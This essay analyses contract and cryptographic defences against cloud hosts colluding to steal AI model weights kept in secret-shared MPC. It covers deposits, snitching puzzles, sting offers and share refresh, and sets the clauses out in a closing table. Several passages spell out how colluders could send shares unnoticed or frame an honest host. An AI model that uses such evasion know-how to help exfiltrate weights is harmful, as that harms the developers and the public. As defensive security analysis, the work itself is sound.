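Secret sharing with snitching gives colluders evidence by placing a puzzle that is too slow to solve inside MPC between the hosts and the secret. Kelkar and colleagues use it for cryptocurrency keys because it prevents a committee from signing inside MPC without first revealing the key to one of its members. Model hosts, however, have to use the weights inside MPC without any of them seeing the weights, so they cannot answer prompts while the weights stay behind the puzzle. Once they have ordinary shares that MPC can work on, they can also pool those shares or run extra prompts without solving the puzzle. The scheme could therefore protect only a copy that nobody is using, such as a backup that the hosts may open if the developer goes out of business.

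The weights cannot be used as evidence of collusion either, because the developer also has them and could frame a host. The same problem arises with wallet keys when the customer keeps a copy, and Kelkar and colleagues leave it to future work.

With two hosts, a leaked share doesn't prove that its holder leaked it, because a dishonest developer can compute it with the other host's help. In the example where the secret is 5 and the shares are 201 and 60, a developer who knows the secret and gets the 60 from the second host can calculate 5 − 60 = −55, which wraps around to 201 because the shares are calculated modulo 256. A program that accepted the 201 as evidence would let the developer and the second host take an honest first host's deposit. An arbitrator has to look at other evidence, such as signed messages and recorded calls.

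Developers can also train a model to give a secret answer to a secret question, then ask a suspected copy that question. This helps if a thief offers the copy to the public, but not if the thief uses it only in private. It also does not identify the host that leaked the weights.

### Putting a price on a model

The hosts' deposits must exceed *V*. If the secret is the key to a wallet, a contract can work out *V* from the wallet's balance. If the balance rises, the contract can require larger deposits, or leave them unchanged and protect only the original amount. Kelkar and colleagues find similar ways to estimate *V* in other cases. For hosts that decrypt blockchain transactions, for example, past payments by traders indicate what an early look is worth.

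Unlike a wallet, a model has no balance, so the developer would have to name a sum to insure. Kelkar and colleagues argue that a client gains nothing by exaggerating this sum. Their argument depends on compensation coming from the hosts' deposits and on thieves gaining only what the owner loses. The second condition holds for wallets but not for stolen weights. The developer still has its model, and the thieves can sell the same copy to several buyers, so they may gain far more than the developer loses. The theft can also harm other people, for instance if a buyer uses the model to attack computer systems. A developer that insures only its own loss will therefore ask for deposits that are too small.

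The price can also change suddenly, since a newly discovered ability may make a model more valuable and a better free model may make it nearly worthless. One of the difficult cases that Kelkar and colleagues list is a public signing service, whose signatures on conflicting documents could be worth almost any amount. A model is more like that service than like a wallet.

Deposits of the necessary size are expensive. Suppose a developer insures its weights for $1 billion, so that *V* is $500 million for each of two hosts, and chooses a safety margin of $100 million. In the basic one-whistle mechanism, each host deposits $600 million. If money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the two deposits cost $60 million a year, which the hosts will add to their fees. In the version that also compensates the client, each host deposits

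2 × 500 + 100 = $1,100 million.

After a valid report, $1 billion goes to the developer and $1.2 billion to the informer. Keeping this money idle costs $110 million a year, or 11% of the insured sum.

### Too few hosts

The margin adds little protection when there are only two hosts, because the mechanism then withstands retaliation deposits only up to the size of the margin, here $100 million each. Two firms that can lock up $600 million for the developer can probably also post retaliation deposits of $100 million each.

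A third host does not necessarily make collusion harder. The five-minutes-per-token system uses three parties, any two of which can recover the secret. Collusion still takes only two parties, but three pairs could do it instead of one. Das and colleagues explain that designers add such helpers to reduce the work in the non-linear steps, so systems with similar speeds can have different security guarantees.

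Larger groups are possible in principle. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested up to 63 parties. In protocols of this type, at most 32 of those parties are needed to recover the secret, which would raise the limit on retaliation deposits to 31 times the margin, or $3.1 billion. But the test ran all the parties on 11 servers from one cloud company. A real service would need dozens of separately owned firms with suitable hardware, and each would be another target for thieves.

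Most of the systems in the review by Das and colleagues also assume that every host follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees. A host that sends false messages might extract secret data without an accomplice. There would then be no follower to report it, so the contract would not help. Protocols that resist such a host exist, but they require considerably more computing resources.

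### A report has to come before the exchange

If a host reports the collusion only after the hosts have pooled their shares, the stolen copy stays in use. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, and a share is at least as large. At a gigabit per second, one host could send its share in about 19 minutes. The developer is unlikely to notice the extra traffic, because hosts running MPC already send each other large amounts of random-looking data. One pass through a small model like BERT-large moves 2.4 GB, so 59 passes move as much data as the theft.

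If the report comes first, the developer can issue new shares that do not work with the old ones. In the small example, it adds 30 to the first share and subtracts 30 from the second, so 201 and 60 become 231 and 30. These still give 5, but the old 201 and the new 30 give 231. Replacing shares every month would also defeat a thief who steals one share in March and the other in June. Replacement does not stop two hosts that both keep their March shares, and the developer cannot check that they have deleted them.

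A follower that reports at once can then safely pretend to cooperate. The developer tells it to send 140 GB of random numbers, which the ringleader cannot distinguish from a real share until it tries to run the model. If the ringleader sends its own share in return, an honest developer will recognise it and can end the contract. An arbitrator deciding about the deposit would still want evidence that the developer could not have fabricated.

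### Buyers who have nothing to lose

An outside buyer, such as a foreign intelligence service, has no deposit to lose, and being reported does it almost no harm. It can therefore ask every host, and if one refuses or reports it, it can still try the others.

The buyer can also collect the shares separately. Each host sends its share to the buyer and never contacts the other, so neither learns the weights or can inform on the other. The only early warning comes from a host that reports the buyer's offer.

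The contract can still deter hosts from colluding. Suppose a buyer offers $1 billion, and a host that accepts a fake offer would lose its $600 million deposit and another $400 million in business. Accepting pays only if fewer than half of such offers are fake, so the developer needs to make slightly more than one fake offer of this size for each real one. Real offers should be rare, which makes this affordable.

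However, states can promise protection from prosecution, threaten a firm's staff, or order a firm to hand over its share and keep quiet about it, and no tester can copy these methods. A deposit has little influence on a host that faces such an order. If one government can give orders to both hosts, the developer in effect has a single host, so it should choose firms in countries that are unlikely to cooperate with each other.

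### Employees who act alone

Engineers with access to the shares at both hosts might copy them without their firms' knowledge. The engineers have no deposit at stake, and a bribe that is trivial to a cloud company could exceed an engineer's lifetime earnings. A firm's deposit encourages it to guard its share, but also gives it a reason to hide any leak it discovers.

One remedy, borrowed from antitrust practice, is to let a firm keep its deposit if it reports its own leak before the developer hears of it. Rewards for employees who report leaks would push the firm to act quickly. The hosts could also keep their shares inside confidential-computing chips whose contents their own staff cannot read. Researchers have broken such hardware before, but a thief would have to break it at both hosts.

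### The strongest contract

In many fast MPC protocols, a trusted dealer supplies the one-time key material. Another clause can make the developer the dealer and have it supply only enough for approved runs. The hosts then cannot run extra prompts at full speed without reusing old material, which exposes differences between hidden values. They could generate new material themselves, but more slowly. This limits unapproved use but does not prove that it happened.

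The table sets out a contract for two hosts with the figures from the $1 billion example.

| Clause | What researchers have proved | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Two hosts with separate owners, in countries that do not cooperate, and both shares needed | One share alone reveals nothing | The owners and governments stay independent |
| A protocol that resists a host that breaks the rules | Such protocols are secure | They can run a large model with hidden weights fast enough |
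| Key material only for approved runs | Nothing about deterrence | Making new material is too slow to be worthwhile |
| A backup copy under secret sharing with snitching | Illegal recovery gives at least one colluder a proof, and nobody can frame an honest host (Dziembowski and colleagues) | Mass hashing stays infeasible inside MPC, and colluders have no trusted helper |
| Deposits of $600 million each, which a lone informer with valid proof collects | Colluders need retaliation deposits above $100 million (Kelkar and colleagues) | *V* is at most $500 million, and a program can check the proof, which holds only for the backup |
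| Deposits that stay locked for years after the hosting ends | This deters hosts that collude with one-off customers, if results verify themselves (Kelkar and colleagues) | The hosts will not keep each other's retaliation deposits for as long |
| Rewards for reporting proposals, checked against sting offers | Nothing | Hosts cannot recognise the tests |
| New shares after every report and at regular intervals | Old and new shares do not combine | At least one host deletes its old share |
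| Rewards for employees, and leniency for a host that reports its own leak | Nothing for hosts | People and firms respond as they do in cartels |

The best proofs therefore cover the backup copy, which is not used to answer prompts. For the copy in use, the contract relies on someone reporting a collusion proposal in time and on an arbitrator judging the report. A guilty host with $600 million at stake would pay almost that much for a false ruling, so the parties need a right of appeal to a court or to a second arbitrator whom neither host can identify in advance.
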